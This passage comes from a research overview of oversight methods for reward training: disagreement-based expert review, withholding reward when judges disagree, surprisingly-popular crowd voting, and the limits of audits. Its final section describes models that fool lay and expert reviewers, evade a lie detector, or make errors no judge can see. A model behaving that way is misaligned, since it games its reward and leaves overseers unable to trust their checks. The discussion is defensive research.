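where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. The score is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split evenly between two labels, and 1 when they all differ. Experts then labeled some high-disagreement remarks and gave their reasons, and an AI model used these to rewrite the guidelines. With the new guidelines, AI labels matched the experts' 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for guidelines that the experts had developed over six months. Every method He and colleagues proposed chose cases by disagreement, so the results don't show how much the choosing itself contributed.

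Cheap judges who all make the same mistake will not disagree, so a system that sends only disagreements to experts would miss these cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* instead uses a detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Suspicious answers go to an expensive, trusted judge, and a cheap one handles the rest. However items are chosen for expert review, the developer needs a separate random sample for the audit, because those items are selected for being unusual.

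### Withholding reward where judges disagree

Sometimes the developer has two conflicting scores and no expert available to settle the matter. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that leaving such answers out of training can work better than averaging the scores. They had a small model write eight answers to each question, and two AI judges rated each answer. Training normally strengthens answers that score above the average of the eight. The disagreement on an answer is

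$$d = \frac{\text{highest rating} - \text{lowest rating}}{\text{points on the scale} - 1}$$

On a five-point scale, ratings of 5 and 2 give a disagreement $d$ of 0.75. When $d$ exceeded a threshold, usually 0.30, the researchers replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

A model trained on the plain average of two judges' ratings scored 0.307 on a medical test. Withholding reward from the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the 0.339 from training with the best single judge. Training with a different pair of judges and giving more weight to confident ratings produced a score of 0.364.

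These results look fragile because they vary with the choice of threshold. On a subset of the medical questions, withholding reward from 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but withholding it from 2% lowered the score to 0.273. There is no obvious reason why removing a few disputed answers would hurt when removing more of them helps. The published margins of error cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern. On a science test, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

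A developer could apply the same rule to two reward models, one trained on lay ratings and one on expert ratings, and withhold the reward when they disagree. Nobody seems to have tried this. One drawback is that if only the expert model scores an answer low, withholding the reward keeps training from encouraging the answer but doesn't discourage it. Liu and colleagues similarly note that their filter could remove cases where one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses. Withholding the reward makes sense when the developer doesn't know which model to trust, but if an audit has shown that the experts are right, the expert model's score should determine the reward.

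### When only a few judges know the answer

A crowd of lay judges may include a few people who know more about the question than the rest, such as a nurse who also takes rating jobs. A majority vote loses what they know. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

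Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these figures roughly but don't know which case they are in, so their average prediction falls between the two. The actual share is 60%, so fewer people say yes than predicted, and the method selects "no". In practice, people who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Similarly, if 70% of lay judges chose eczema but had predicted, on average, that 85% would, the method would select ringworm.

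Across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Some of the questions asked art professionals and lay people to guess the prices of 90 artworks. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing a price above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. In effect, the method lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

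The method also did better than a majority vote at pooling dermatologists' judgments of 80 images of skin lesions, but that result doesn't show that lay people can diagnose them. It helped least on general knowledge questions put to online workers, where it reduced errors by 14%, compared with 48% for state capitals. Those workers mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for a surprise. Paid raters of chatbot answers may resemble them. The method also can't recover an answer that no one in the crowd knows.

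*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from single answers to rankings, which would suit contractors who rank several answers at once. The method may not suit AI judges, because *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did worse than a majority vote at combining AI models' answers.

With many questions, a developer can also look for the knowledgeable people directly. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) estimates each person's expertise from their answers and predictions, without an answer key. Finding these people is easier when there is a key. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among users of an app labeled 78.2% of medical images correctly, while a single dermatologist labeled 74.7% correctly.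 Choosing the users who had done best on earlier images and giving them more weight added another three or four percentage points. A developer who finds such people may need fewer experts than the audit suggested.

### How the audit can fail

An audit based on the gap can't detect a shared blind spot, because an error that both groups make equally cancels out. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that such errors are common even when judges differ greatly in ability. The weak AI judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. A developer can look for blind spots by planting known errors in the sample. If physicians catch only a third of them, a small gap on medical questions shouldn't reassure the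 developer.

Experts will also miss more as models improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some AI-generated arguments may be impossible for people to evaluate. As a model gets better at persuading, the gap might widen while the model fools only the lay judges, then close once it fools the experts too. A developer who saw only the gap closing would think that oversight had improved. To tell improved oversight from fooled experts, the developer needs to know the correct answers, for example from a later diagnosis or from a program that fails in use.

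Cost limits how often anyone can run the audit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a reward model, estimates that each comparison by trained annotators cost between $0.10 and $0.70. A specialist who charges $150 an hour and spends five minutes on an answer costs $12.50 per rating. With three specialists rating each of 200 answers, one task type costs $7,500 to audit and 50 types cost $375,000. Auditing all 50 at five checkpoints would cost almost $1.9 million. A developer could audit every type once and then follow only the few with the largest gaps, but would miss problems that arose in the others during training.

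The audit also stops working if the developer trains against it. A chatbot rewarded for a small gap would learn to please both groups, which it could do by making errors that neither can see. The lie-detector project reduces a similar risk, that a model will learn to evade the detector, by using the detector only when labeling the data. Likewise, a developer can keep the audit's ratings out of the reward and use them only to decide who should judge which tasks.

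Even choosing between finished versions by their measured gaps tends to make the chosen version's gap look smaller than it is. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot all have a true gap of 14 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3.2 points. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will average about 9 points, and a developer who picks that version will think it is safer than the others. Measuring its gap again, with fresh outputs and experts who had no part in the choice, would give a figure of about 14.
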